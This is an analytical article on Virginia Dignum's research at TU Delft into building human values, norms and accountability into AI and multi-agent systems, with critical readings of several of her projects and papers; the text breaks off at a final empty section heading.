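# Virginia Dignum's work on responsible artificial intelligence at TU Delft

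## Dignum's years at Delft and her work with its ethicists

Virginia Dignum is a computer scientist who studies how to incorporate human values into the design of artificial intelligence (AI). Until autumn 2018 she worked at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, in the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, where the university's philosophers of technology also worked.

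According to the author's note in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on AI and the European labour market, Dignum spent more than twelve years in consultancy and system development, working on expert systems and knowledge management, before she took her doctorate at Utrecht University in 2004. Her thesis was a formal model of how organisations interact. In 2006 the Dutch research council NWO gave her a Veni grant, an award for early-career researchers, to work on organisations made up of software agents.

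In this field, an agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals. In a multi-agent system, several agents, often built by different owners, interact in a shared setting, as bidding programs do in an online auction. The auction's organiser cannot rewrite everyone else's software, so it must rely on norms. A norm is a rule about what someone in a given role must, may or must not do, such as a requirement that the winning bidder pay within three days. A value is something a person or organisation considers worth pursuing, such as fairness or privacy. Values are much vaguer than norms, and most of Dignum's work at Delft concerns the gap between the two.

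At Delft, Dignum was an associate professor in the Information and Communication Technology group. TU Delft's *Dr. M. V. Dignum* describes her field as social artificial intelligence and lists her as executive director of the Delft Design for Values Institute, which brings together the university's researchers on values in technology. In October 2018 she became a professor at Umeå University in Sweden, in one of the first chairs funded by the Swedish research programme WASP. Hansson reports in *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI* that she remained associated with her Delft faculty.

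### Design for Values and the value hierarchy

Design for Values means stating human values openly and building them into a technology from the start. People also call it value-sensitive design, after the method Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in human-computer interaction research. Its main advocates at Delft included Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and philosophy of technology, and Ibo van de Poel.

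The approach assumes that technology is not neutral. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) explains that a product's moral consequences depend on its design as well as its use. An engineer who pays no attention to values will therefore still build some in by accident. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) starts from the same premise and asks designers to draw out the values of everyone with a stake in a system before building it.

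Designers also have to judge the values they collect. Van de Poel distinguishes what people happen to find important from what they have reason to value, and only the second should guide a design. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *What is Design for Values?* gives the example of stakeholders with racist values, which designers should know about but not build for.

Even a well-justified value is too abstract to program. To address this, Van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy in 2013, a diagram with values at the top, norms beneath them and design requirements at the bottom. In one of his cases, an e-health app, the value is privacy. If the designers understand privacy as control over one's own information, a norm would be that the app may pass on a patient's data only to people the patient has chosen. That norm leads to requirements that a programmer can build and a tester can check,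 such as a database that records each patient's choices and a screen where the patient can change them later.

The same diagram also works from the bottom up if one asks why at each step. The app keeps a record of choices so that data goes only where the patient has agreed to send it, which matters for privacy. This direction is useful for existing systems because it can reveal values that the designers never wrote down.

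The app's design depends largely on what its designers mean by privacy. If they mean secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. If they mean what the theorist Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, information should travel only where the customs of its setting allow, so that a doctor may see a medical record and an employer may not. The app then needs rules about data flows in its basic structure. Both readings of privacy are defensible, and they produce noticeably different apps. Engineers who use the hierarchy still have to make the moral judgement, but they put it in writing, where others can object to it.

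Dignum adopted the hierarchy but changed the upward link. In her version, "for the sake of" describes the way down, from value to requirement, and "counts as" describes the way up. In a given context, meeting a requirement counts as following a norm, which counts as honouring a value. The two links differ because a team can add a consent screen for the sake of privacy and still fail, since nobody reads it, whereas saying that the screen counts as consent means deciding that it is enough. A computer can apply a "counts as" rule, which is presumably its attraction for a computer scientist, but the rule contains a moral judgment that somebody has to defend.

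Values can also conflict. A lighter car uses less energy but makes it harder to fit safety features such as airbags. Designers can trade the two values off on a common scale, set a minimum for each, specify one of them differently, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict. Van de Poel applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to this problem in a chapter of the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Handbook of Ethics, Values and Technological Design*, which he edited with van den Hoven and Pieter Vermaas. The theorem implies that no procedure can combine separate scores for several values into one overall score without violating at least one minimally reasonable condition. In another chapter, Peter Kroes and van de Poel add that nobody can measure moral values objectively, as one can physical quantities, because no network of well-tested theory supports the scale. They think technical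 codes and standards can still support a reasonable consensus on how to measure values.

Dignum co-wrote a chapter for the same handbook, *Design for values in software development* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Tan, 2015). They note that organisations increasingly assemble software from services that other parties provide. Such software has to comply with privacy law and may also have to serve aims like care for the environment, yet they find no development method that handles values explicitly. They propose Value-Sensitive Software Development, which makes explicit how the values, the field of use and the finished product relate, partly to make the software easier to maintain. The underlying complaint, which Aldewereld and Dignum give in *Social Responsibility in System Design*, is that designers make many detailed choices but leave the values behind them implicit, so the software may turn out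 differently from what anyone foresaw.

Three computer scientists from the Information and Communication Technology group wrote the handbook chapter, taking up the ethicists' programme in a book that the ethicists edited. The computer scientists and ethicists did joint research through student projects. Both of the main projects tried to measure values, which Kroes and van de Poel had urged caution about.

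### The MOOD platform

Massive Open Online Deliberation, or MOOD, is a website for structured public debate. Four Delft students built the prototype in a ten-week design course, drawing on an unpublished draft by van den Hoven and Dignum, who then wrote a paper about the prototype with them. Verdiesen, Cligge and colleagues presented the paper, *MOOD*, at a 2016 workshop on ethics in the design of intelligent agents.

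The project is based on the difference between social acceptance, the empirical fact of whether people go along with a proposal, and moral acceptability, an ethical judgement about the proposal itself. If a city wants to ban polluting vehicles from its centre, for example, residents who breathe the air may welcome the ban while shop owners who expect to lose income oppose it. A vote would show which side is larger, but not whether the ban spreads its costs fairly.

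A debate on the platform has four stages. In the first, someone proposes an open question and has four weeks to gather support, with an initial threshold of ten votes. Participants then propose alternatives, give arguments for and against them, and attach a source to each factual claim. In the third stage, each participant ranks the five alternatives with the most support. The software combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the alternatives in pairs and always selects the one that beats every other, if there is one. The result represents social acceptance. Participants next answer seven moral questions about each alternative, and in the last stage the site publishes both sets of results side by side.

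The seven questions come from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychology instrument, and cover harm, fairness and authority. The students reworded them after testers found the originals hard to follow. The original asks how much it matters to a person's moral thinking "whether or not some people were treated differently", while the MOOD version asks whether someone would be treated differently as a result of this alternative. This changes the question, and the team did not check whether the new version measures anything reliably. The scoring is also crude, because Verdiesen, Dignum and Van Den Hoven (2018), in *Measuring moral acceptability in E-deliberation*, a longer journal article on the platform, use a simple average. Agreement that someone suffers counts against an alternative, while agreement that someone cares for the vulnerable counts in its favour. Averaging the two would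 let one cancel the other unless the team reversed one of the scales, which the article does not describe.

A deeper problem is that averaging people's views on harm and fairness cannot establish moral acceptability if moral acceptability does not depend on what people think. The 2018 article partly concedes this when it lists among its limitations that psychologists designed the questionnaire to reveal personal moral views, not to judge complex issues. It also says that a high or low score should not decide anything by itself, and is only something for policy makers to consider alongside the vote.

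The article's second method looks more promising. Participants rank the alternatives, name the values that each one promotes or damages, explain to one another what they mean by those values, and then rank again. This is close to the collective moral deliberation that Van de Poel accepts as one way to scrutinise stakeholders' values. The authors call the general approach "ethics by participation" and contrast it with work that tries to make machines reason about ethics, because in their approach people do the reasoning and the software organises it.

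They tried this method in July 2017 at the G1000, a citizens' event in Rotterdam that combined in-person discussion with online structuring. Of 1,500 people invited, 616 took an active part. They discussed 65 issues on education, identity, radicalisation, social media and cooperation. (The article once gives the number as 95, but its counts by topic add up to 65.) Each issue had four alternatives, including doing nothing. After the discussion of values, half of the participants changed their ranking, and the group's first choice changed on 15 of the 65 issues. For example, on how to make educators aware of the skills children need, the first choice changed from extra dialogue between schools and parents to drama lessons with parents taking part.

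Among the 303 people who filled in an exit questionnaire, 77% of those who had changed their ranking reported understanding the others' position better, as did 60.5% of those who had not. This is decent evidence that the exercise got people to listen. It is harder to tell whether talking about values caused these results, because no comparison group discussed the same issues in the ordinary way and then ranked them again. A changed ranking is also not necessarily a morally better one.

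### The survey on autonomous weapons

Ilse Verdiesen, one of the MOOD students, also carried out the other joint project. Van den Hoven chaired the committee for her master's thesis, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017), with Dignum as first supervisor and the Delft philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio as second. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) observe in a later article, *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that campaigners often say such weapons cross a moral line, but that hardly anyone had studied which values people connect with them. They define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria after a human has decided to deploy it, and that no human can stop once the attack has begun.

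Respondents read a short story about a military convoy near Mosul in Iraq. A drone protecting the convoy detects a car approaching at speed, with four people and large weapon-shaped objects inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks, killing everyone in the car and five children playing near the road. In one of the story's three versions, a human operated the drone. In another it was autonomous, and the third added that the autonomous drone weighed its options independently before deciding. The rest of the wording was the same, so the researchers could attribute differences in the answers to the kind of drone.

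Respondents then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), on blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. The team had chosen these from the literature, a small online survey and interviews with experts. One sample was 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, of whom 149 were military and 227 were men. The other was 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

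The results were most consistent for anxiety. Among defence ministry staff, the statement that the drone's actions were worrying scored 53 on average for the human-operated drone, and 67 and 72 for the two autonomous versions. Among civilians, the scores were 58, 66 and 70. The samples differed on human dignity. Defence staff gave the human-operated drone 36 for respecting it and the autonomous versions 28 and 24, whereas civilians gave all three around 30. The article nevertheless presents both anxiety and dignity as common ground for the debate. The data support this for anxiety, but for dignity they support it only among the defence staff.

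Defence staff blamed the human-operated drone more than the autonomous ones, which surprised the researchers, and civilians did the opposite. This may be partly due to the wording of the survey statement, which said that "the drone" was to blame. Some readers of the human-operated story may have taken that to include the operator, and their answers can't be distinguished from those of readers who meant the machine.

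Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They had not validated their questions, both samples were Western and unrepresentative, and they recruited the defence sample through an e-mail that about 40 military contacts forwarded. They also acknowledge that anxiety is an emotion and not a moral value, which is awkward because their most consistent finding was about anxiety.

The survey supplies candidate values for the top row of the value hierarchy, but nothing for the rows below. It does not establish what respect for human dignity would require of a drone, or whether any drone could meet that requirement. The authors proposed to build a value hierarchy for autonomous weapons next, and to write its norms as formal rules of the type "X counts as Y in context C", so that people who disagreed could point to the exact step they rejected.

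## Formal models that turn values into rules and choices

Dignum had used rules of much the same form since before she came to Delft, for a more practical purpose. A company or hospital that lets in outside software agents, like the organiser of an online auction, cannot control their code but needs fairly predictable results from them. The agents might as well be ordinary programs if it dictates every step, but nobody can predict how the whole system will behave if they interact freely.

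Her answer was a framework she named OperA. *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) set out an early version, which she developed in her doctoral thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004). *Organizing Multiagent Systems* (Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, 2005) merged OperA with HARMONIA, a framework for heavily regulated organisations, to form OMNI (Organizational Model for Normative Institutions). All three authors, including Frank Dignum, were then at Utrecht University. Virginia Dignum later extended this work at Delft.

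### Roles, contracts and landmarks

OperA splits the design of an agent organisation into three models. The organisational model lists the roles, with the objectives, rights and norms of each, and the scenes in which they interact. It does not specify which agents will fill the roles. The social model consists of contracts between the organisation and the agents that take up roles, which Dignum and her co-authors compare to labour contracts. The interaction model consists of contracts between agents on how to carry out a particular scene.

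OMNI's main example is an academic conference whose designers expect each reviewer to take five papers. An agent named Anne accepts the reviewer's role as it stands, so its contract has no extra clauses. Another agent, Bob, negotiates one extra clause, which limits Bob to three papers. The organiser then knows in advance that two reviews must come from elsewhere.

Designers specify landmarks for the scenes. These are states that the agents must reach, by whatever means they choose. In the review scene, two reviewers must receive each paper by one deadline and report on it by a later one. The more detailed a landmark is, the less freedom the agent has. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues warn against dividing objectives too finely, because an agent with only one way to meet its objective is just a traditional program.

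### From a value to a violation

The conference example starts from the statutes of the International Foundation for Multiagent Systems (IFMAS), a non-profit corporation that promotes science and technology. Sharing information is one of its values, though this is only implicit in the statutes. For this value, the designer adds a norm requiring IFMAS to disseminate research.

"Disseminate" is still too vague to check, so the designer decides that, for IFMAS, organising a seminar counts as disseminating research. The designer also defines organising a seminar as sending out a call for papers, getting the papers reviewed and arranging sessions. The duty to get papers reviewed then passes from IFMAS to the reviewers. Finally, the designer adds a condition and a time limit that were only implied before, so that once a reviewer has received a paper, it must report on it before the deadline.

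This is precise, but it only describes what ought to happen, and a program needs something to look for. OMNI gets this from a reduction by John-Jules Meyer, Dignum's thesis supervisor, which translates the logic of obligation into a logic of actions and their results:

O(a) = [not a]V

O(a) means that action a is obligatory, and V is a violation. Square brackets mean that what follows them always holds after the action inside them. An action is therefore obligatory exactly when not doing it leads to a violation, and prohibited when doing it leads to one, written F(a) = [a]V. For example, the conference's organisers may not submit papers, so a violation follows if one of them does.

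The designer labels the late reviewer's violation V4. It occurs when someone has assigned the paper, the deadline has passed and the reviewer has not reported. The definition also includes the roles that must watch for the violation (the organiser and the session chair), a sanction (deleting the reviewer from the committee list) and a repair (assigning the paper to a new reviewer with a new deadline). The repair is arguably the most useful part, since punishing the first reviewer does not get the paper reviewed.

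A reviewer can still choose not to report and take the sanction, and Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues expect sophisticated agents to work out when breaking a norm benefits them. This is a sensible way to treat agents that one can't reprogram, but it works only if they have something to lose. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies contracts and norms to agents built on large language models, which typically exist for only one task and so lose nothing by being struck off a list. The proposed contracts instead set budgets and quality thresholds, and a violation automatically terminates the contract.

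The organisation can also observe only what agents do, not their reasons. One norm in the conference example is that reviewers should judge papers on quality alone. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues concede that nobody can check this directly, because the decision happens inside the agent. They suggest a weaker norm that requires reviewers to give objective reasons for their verdicts. A reviewer with a grudge can still satisfy it by finding real but minor faults in a rival's paper. Another rule helps a little by requiring reviewers who receive a direct colleague's paper to refuse it by the next day.

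### What the links can and cannot establish

OMNI links each procedure to the rule behind it, and that rule to a norm and a value. If a regulation changes, designers can find the parts of the system that depend on it. When its instructions don't cover a situation, a sufficiently sophisticated agent can also follow the links to the norm and find another way to comply.

None of this shows that the designer translated the values correctly. In OMNI, a value means the list of norms that the designer attached to it. If the designer forgets an important norm, the value becomes narrower, and nothing in the formal model shows that a norm is missing. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues say they do not intend to provide a logic of values, so there is nothing independent to check the list against.

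Their longer example, the CARREL system for allocating human organs in Spain, illustrates the difficulty. The Spanish transplant organisation's values include "appropriate" and "equal" distribution. The designers put legal bans on discrimination by race, sex and ideology under "equal", and a duty to ensure that an organ suits its recipient under "appropriate". Under one of the compatibility rules for this duty, certain kidneys from donors aged 60 to 73 can go only to recipients aged 60 or over.

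There may well be good medical reasons for that rule, but it also treats patients differently by age. Its links lead up to "appropriate" but bypass "equal", where somebody might have questioned it. The links would help only a critic who already suspected the rule.

### Extensions at Delft

At Delft, Dignum continued the formal work in *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2011), again with Frank Dignum. She also studied systems in which organisations work together, such as supply chains. In *An Agent Based Inter-organizational Collaboration Framework*, Jiang, Dignum and Tan argue that a model at a single level of detail becomes either enormous or too vague to guide anyone. Their extension, OperA+, lets a role contain an organisation with its own roles. For example, a port authority could treat a shipping company as one role, while the company's own model divides that role among planners, drivers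 and clerks. The company can then rearrange its staff with little effect on its partners' models.

In *OperA+*, Jiang (2013) added contexts, which let a system switch to a different set of roles and norms when circumstances change. Jiang also proposed methods for checking whether behaviour complies with the norms and whether different organisations' norms are consistent, and applied the framework to international trade and the Dutch railways. A computer can check whether norms are consistent, but not whether they are faithful to a value, and consistent norms can all be bad. Jiang left open whether the method improves collaboration between organisations and how to measure that.

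In their 2014 abstract on social responsibility in system design, Aldewereld and Dignum applied the idea of explicit links between values and requirements to ordinary software. Their example is a Delft web page for online courses that asks permission before storing a cookie, for privacy, and can read text aloud, for equality. If the university replaced the page with a tablet app that did not use cookies, a developer who knew only the requirement would delete the permission request, while one who knew it was there for privacy would look for another way to protect it. Aldewereld and Dignum suggest keeping the data on the tablet and making its communication with the server anonymous.

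The new design is justified by the assumption that the user owns the tablet and is responsible for its security. On a tablet that a family shares, the design could expose one person's data to another, and the diagram would still connect it to privacy. Explicit links make a design easier to revise, but someone still has to notice when an assumption fails.

### Choosing a meal by its values

In OperA and OMNI, the agents remain black boxes. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017), which Dignum co-authored at Delft, puts values inside a single agent. It uses a BDI agent, a program with beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Such an agent often has several plans for the same goal, and the programmer decides which has priority, sometimes just by the order of the plans in a file.

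In their scenario, a care robot must provide a meal for an elderly person. The options are toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local company and pizza from a multinational, which is cheaper but less sustainable. Four values are at stake: the user's desire, health, wealth and sustainability. These values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and Van de Poel's value hierarchy connects them to the robot's goals.

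The programmer annotates each plan with its effect on each value, in points. Every value also has a target and a current state. The state falls over time if nothing serves the value, so a neglected value gradually becomes more pressing. This allows for exceptions that a fixed ranking would rule out, such as a slice of birthday cake for someone who is trying to lose weight. The agent looks for the combination of plans that minimises the sum, over all values v, of

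salience(v) × (max{target(v) − state(v), 0})²

Salience is the weight of a value for the current goal. The state has to include the plan's expected effects, since otherwise every plan would get the same score. A value that has reached its target adds nothing to the sum. Because the formula squares each shortfall, one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

In the main test, all four values have equal salience and a target of 100. Their current states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. With the frozen meal, health rises to 60, wealth falls to 73 and sustainability rises to 35. The shortfalls are 40, 27 and 65, and their squares add up to 6,554. The same calculation for every meal, with salience set to 1, gives these scores:

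| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The figures for the local pizza are averages, because the customer walks there in good weather and drives in bad weather, and the two are equally likely.

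Cranefield and colleagues report that the local pizza was the best choice in this test, but on their printed numbers it scores well below the frozen meal. The pizza is ahead only on desire, which is already above its target and so adds nothing to its score. The frozen meal is ahead on everything else, so changing the weights could not make the pizza win. Either the program used different numbers or a different formula from the printed ones, or the reported result is a mistake. Other results in the paper do fit the plans' effects, such as the choice of the frozen meal when all four values are equally important and of toast when wealth overrides the rest.

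A reader can find this slip with a calculator, which is an advantage of such an explicit method. Errors in the annotations would be much harder to find. Toast lowers health by ten points and pizza by five, but the authors give no measurement to support either figure. They also don't explain why a point of health should be worth the same as a point of wealth. Kroes and van de Poel's doubts about measuring moral values objectively apply fully here. The authors tested only this one scenario, which the solver handled in about a quarter of a second, and left larger problems to future work.

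### Explaining the choice

Cranefield and colleagues expected that values would help an agent explain its decisions, but left the mechanism for later. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues supplied one in *Why Bad Coffee?*, a 2021 journal article that they summarised in 2022. By then, Virginia and Frank Dignum were both at Umeå. The team drew on research by the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their actions by their beliefs, desires and "valuings", meaning what they like or dislike about an action or its outcome.

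Their example is Jo, an academic visiting another university, who needs coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee and requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has a good machine in her office. A shop sells very good coffee. The agent's program contains a tree of goals and the options for reaching each one. When someone asks why the agent did something, an algorithm goes through the tree and collects the conditions that made the chosen option possible, the reasons other options were unavailable, and the preferences among those that remained. An agent that went to the shop could answer that it had money, that Ann was not in her office, and that it preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

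The algorithm can add to an explanation the goal an action served, any earlier attempt that failed, and what the team calls links, such as paying in order to get the coffee. These details come from the tree that guided the action and a record of what the agent did, so the explanation isn't a plausible story made up afterwards. It doesn't show whether the preferences in the tree are good.

The researchers tested the explanations with people twice. In the first study, 109 participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk read the coffee scenario. Each saw one of the agent's three possible choices and ranked five explanations for it. Explanations that combined valuings with beliefs, and those that made a specific comparison between the options, did better than the rest. The bare statement that this was the best coffee available came last, except in the group whose agent had gone to the shop,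 where it did fairly well.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, describe the other study, which recruited mostly through universities. In its scenario, a phone assistant buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home, and participants again ranked five explanations. An explanation that included valuings had about eleven times the odds of being preferred. Beliefs and desires helped much less, and links made an explanation less popular. However, only one of the five explanations contained links, and it was also the longest, so its length may have put people off.

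Both studies measured which explanations people like, not whether explanations do any good. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, included a group that received no explanation. The analysis covered 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each. One group received full explanations, and another shorter ones that covered only why the system did one thing instead of another.

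Neither full nor shorter explanations produced more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people given a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Shorter explanations produced more trust than full ones, and Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. With about 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that explaining more increases trust.

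### Writing everything down in advance

All these models require people to write down what matters before the system runs, such as roles, violations or the number of points pizza gets. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, concede that this limits traditional agents, which may lack the knowledge to act in situations nobody anticipated. Agents built on language models nearly always find something to do, but it may be the wrong thing. In the paper's example, an agent has to make an appointment with someone who is unavailable, and books a meeting with somebody else instead of trying another day.

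Dignum and Dignum propose starting with a traditional agent and giving a language model specific parts of the job, such as the practical details of a complex action. The traditional agent would then check that the result is the expected one. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a different combination, ChatBDI, in which the language model updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions within a BDI structure. The model therefore makes the choice that Cranefield and colleagues had tried to make open to inspection. Dignum and Dignum's approach lets people inspect more of that choice, but its check works only if someone has already specified the right result.

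## The principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency

In 2017, Dignum proposed that designers base AI systems on accountability, responsibility and transparency, or ART. AI researchers often characterise agents by their autonomy, their interaction with others and their ability to adapt. She meant the ART principles to complement these properties, since people have more reason to ask why a machine acted, and who is responsible for it, when nobody was controlling it. For example, if a robot uses a formula to choose meals and chooses badly, the formula doesn't determine who should answer for the choice.

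Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. Accountability, in the sense Dignum uses most often, requires reasons for the refusal, for example that rent takes up too much of the applicant's income. Responsibility requires a link from the refusal to the people behind it, such as the developers who trained the model and the manager who chose the cut-off. Transparency requires that an inspector be able to examine how the software works and where its data came from. A bank could meet one of these requirements and fail another, for example by publishing all its code but giving the applicant no usable reason, or by giving a good reason but concealing who built the software.

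### How the wording changed

Dignum presented ART on 8 June 2017 at the AI for Good Global Summit, organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the XPRIZE Foundation. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit session* (2017) includes a rough transcript of her talk. *Responsible Autonomy*, dated 9 June, defines the principles twice, in the introduction and in a later passage. Dignum reworded the definitions that September in her paper on AI and the European labour market, and used the new wording again in the Delft Design for Values Institute's essay *The ART of AI Design* (March 2018).

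| Where | Accountability | Responsibility | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignum, *Responsible Autonomy*, introduction | One can derive the decision from the algorithms and data | A clear chain links the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else who contributed | People can inspect the algorithms and the data, including the data's origin |
| The same paper, later passage | Answerability, blameworthiness and liability | Being in charge, or being the cause of success or failure | Openness of data, processes and results |
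| ITU transcript, June 2017 | Why the system took a step and used particular data | Stewardship of data and algorithms, including who has access | People can inspect and verify the algorithms |
| Dignum, September 2017, and the March 2018 essay | Explaining and justifying decisions to users and others the system deals with | The role of people, and the system's ability to answer for decisions and identify errors | Describing, inspecting and reproducing how the system decides and learns, and governing its data |

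The change in accountability matters most, because whether a decision can be derived from an algorithm is a fact about software, while liability is the legal position of a person or company. Either can exist without the other. A manufacturer may be liable for a boiler explosion that nobody can explain, and a program whose decisions can be fully explained still has no money to pay compensation.

Responsibility is the principle whose meaning changes most. It first refers to a chain of people, then to causation a few pages later, and in the talk mostly to looking after data. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Three Principles on Which AI Development Should Be Based* (2017) quotes a journalist's neater version of the talk, which adds that "people hold responsibility for systems". From September onwards, responsibility also includes a machine's ability to answer for its decisions, which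 seems very close to the answerability that *Responsible Autonomy* had put under accountability. Transparency changes least, although the September wording usefully adds that people should be able to reproduce what the system did.

### Four ways to settle a moral decision

The causal sense of responsibility comes from a part of *Responsible Autonomy* about who or what should make a moral decision. Dignum describes four arrangements and assigns accountability, responsibility and transparency differently in each.

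Under human control, a person makes the decisions. This covers both an autopilot that a human supervises and a "guardian angel" system that supervises the human. The system must reason in real time, explain its behaviour and show its internal state in a form the user understands, so that the user knows enough to intervene when needed. Dignum delegates all three principles to the user. This is odd for transparency, because users cannot inspect a system that its builders have closed. It is also unfair to a driver who is handed back the controls a second before a crash.

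Regulation builds the decision into the environment. Dignum's example is a smart highway, where the infrastructure controls the cars so that they never meet a moral dilemma. Designers need a formal link from values to norms to behaviour, much as in her organisational models, and institutions to monitor the result. The moral reasoning can be done in advance. Accountability and responsibility lie with the institutions, and the system itself must be transparent. This seems the tidiest arrangement, but someone must control the whole environment, which is much easier on a motorway than in a street where children play.

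An artificial moral agent is a machine that weighs moral considerations itself when it makes decisions. It needs the same formal link, rules for reasoning, some moral training from labelled examples, and enough speed to do all this in real time. Dignum assigns all three principles to the machine, which is accountable because it explains its decisions, responsible because it deliberates, and transparent because its designers require it to be.

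The last arrangement is random choice. The argument for it is that a machine facing two wrong options can avoid deliberately choosing a wrong by leaving the decision to chance. Dignum concludes that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible here, and her table of computing requirements omits this option. Under her first definition, however, the chain of responsibility would still lead to whoever decided to make the machine choose at random. She also suggests that randomness resembles human behaviour, but the evidence she cites is that people under time pressure favour justice and fairness over careful reasoning, which is different from choosing at random.

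The paper is inconsistent about the artificial moral agent. In Dignum's table it is accountable, but her text describes machine decision-making as responsible and not accountable, because one can point to the machine as the cause of a decision even when its learned algorithms cannot explain it. She contrasts this with chief executives who have said they are accountable for a company's decisions but not responsible for fraud in it. The table and text could be reconciled if the table covers machines that can explain themselves and the text covers those that can't, but the latter would not meet her definition of an artificial moral agent, which requires a machine to explain its behaviour in moral terms.

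In her conclusion, she also says that AI systems, as artefacts, are fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine is responsible because it deliberates. In 2017 she treated the matter as open and called for exact definitions of autonomy and responsibility for machines, but her 2019 book rejects the idea.

### What a moral machine would have to compute

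Dignum uses the trolley problem to show that programmers cannot simply add "moral reasoning" to a machine, because different ethical theories can call for different actions. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone at a lever can divert it onto a track with one person. A consequentialist machine, which judges actions by their results, would pull the lever to save more lives. A duty-based machine would consult rules such as traffic law and perhaps human rights. On the human-rights view she describes, it would not pull the lever, because nobody may make decisions about other people's lives. A virtue-based machine, which asks what a person of good character would do, would also do nothing, since such a person would not deliberately harm anyone.

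These assignments are rather loose. In the September paper, Dignum gives the rule against deliberate harm to the duty-based machine instead. A machine's decisions also depend on how it ranks values. A self-driving car that puts pleasure first would tend to protect the passenger, while one that puts benevolence first would tend to protect the pedestrian. Doing nothing may not spare a machine from criticism either. Dignum cites work by Malle in which people expected robots to act, and blamed them less for acting and more for failing to act.

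The three machines need different kinds of reasoning. The consequentialist one has to predict the consequences of each action. The duty-based one has to represent its possible actions and compare them with the norms of the institutions around it. The virtue-based one has to reason about its motives as well as the actions and consequences that follow from them, and Dignum thinks it would also need a way to deal with regret. She names families of logic that might help, but describes the proposals as a sketch.

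Dignum concedes that under all of these ethical approaches, it may be impossible for any computer or human to gather and compare all the relevant information in time. The consequences of an action have no natural end, so a designer has to decide how far ahead the machine should look. A duty-based approach also requires prediction. A car may have a duty to stay in its lane and a duty not to hit anyone, and only a prediction can show whether it can fulfil both.

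One of Dignum's suggestions is to train a classifier to label actions right or wrong, much as other classifiers tell cats from dogs. This might guide a machine's actions, but she says accountability also requires explanation. By September she was writing that deep-learning systems could not link their decisions to inputs in a way people understand, and a moral classifier built with deep learning would have the same defect.

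### The car and the pedestrian

In September 2017 and again in March 2018, Dignum asked who would be to blame if a self-driving car harmed a pedestrian. The car might, for example, brake too late for someone crossing the road at dusk.

Accountability would require an explanation of why the vehicle didn't brake earlier. The explanation would have to include what the sensors detected, what the software took the object to be and why the vehicle kept its speed, so a log of sensor readings would not be enough. Dignum also wants systems to represent the values and norms they use, so the explanation should show whether, for instance, a preference for a smooth ride delayed the braking.

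In the Delft Design for Values Institute's essay, the chain of responsibility for a self-driving car includes the builder of its sensors, the builder of the software that picks its path, the authorities that allowed it on the road, and the owner who adjusted its settings. Dignum also asks whether the car itself might be to blame, because its behaviour comes partly from its own learning.

For transparency, investigators would need to inspect the software, find out where its training data came from, and replay the decision. They might find that the data included few images of people at dusk. This is harder if the car keeps learning, because its software may have changed by a month after it hit the pedestrian, and investigators would need a saved copy of the earlier version.

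Even if all this succeeded, it would not settle how to divide the blame. The sensors may have met their specification, while the software company had assumed slightly better ones. The authorities may have tested the car only by day, and the owner may have chosen a permitted setting that brakes late. ART would help establish these facts, but it gives no rule for weighing them. Dignum leaves liability to governments and citizens, which is reasonable for a computer scientist, but her chain of responsibility therefore identifies who might be to blame without assigning each a share.

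She went slightly further in XPRIZE's *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*, an essay from her time at Delft. She associates accountability with liability and says that the car "is not accountable, it is an artefact", though it represents all the people and organisations behind it. This rules out blaming the car and contradicts the table in *Responsible Autonomy*, but she does not say how to divide liability among those the car represents.

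ART also leaves open how much safety or accuracy to give up for a system that people can understand. In September 2017 Dignum wanted researchers to aim for transparency "rather than performance". The XPRIZE essay is milder, warning only against focusing on performance alone. The difference is important for a car, because pedestrians might well prefer one that brakes reliably for obscure reasons to one that can explain its decisions but brakes less reliably.

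### Accountability as a conversation

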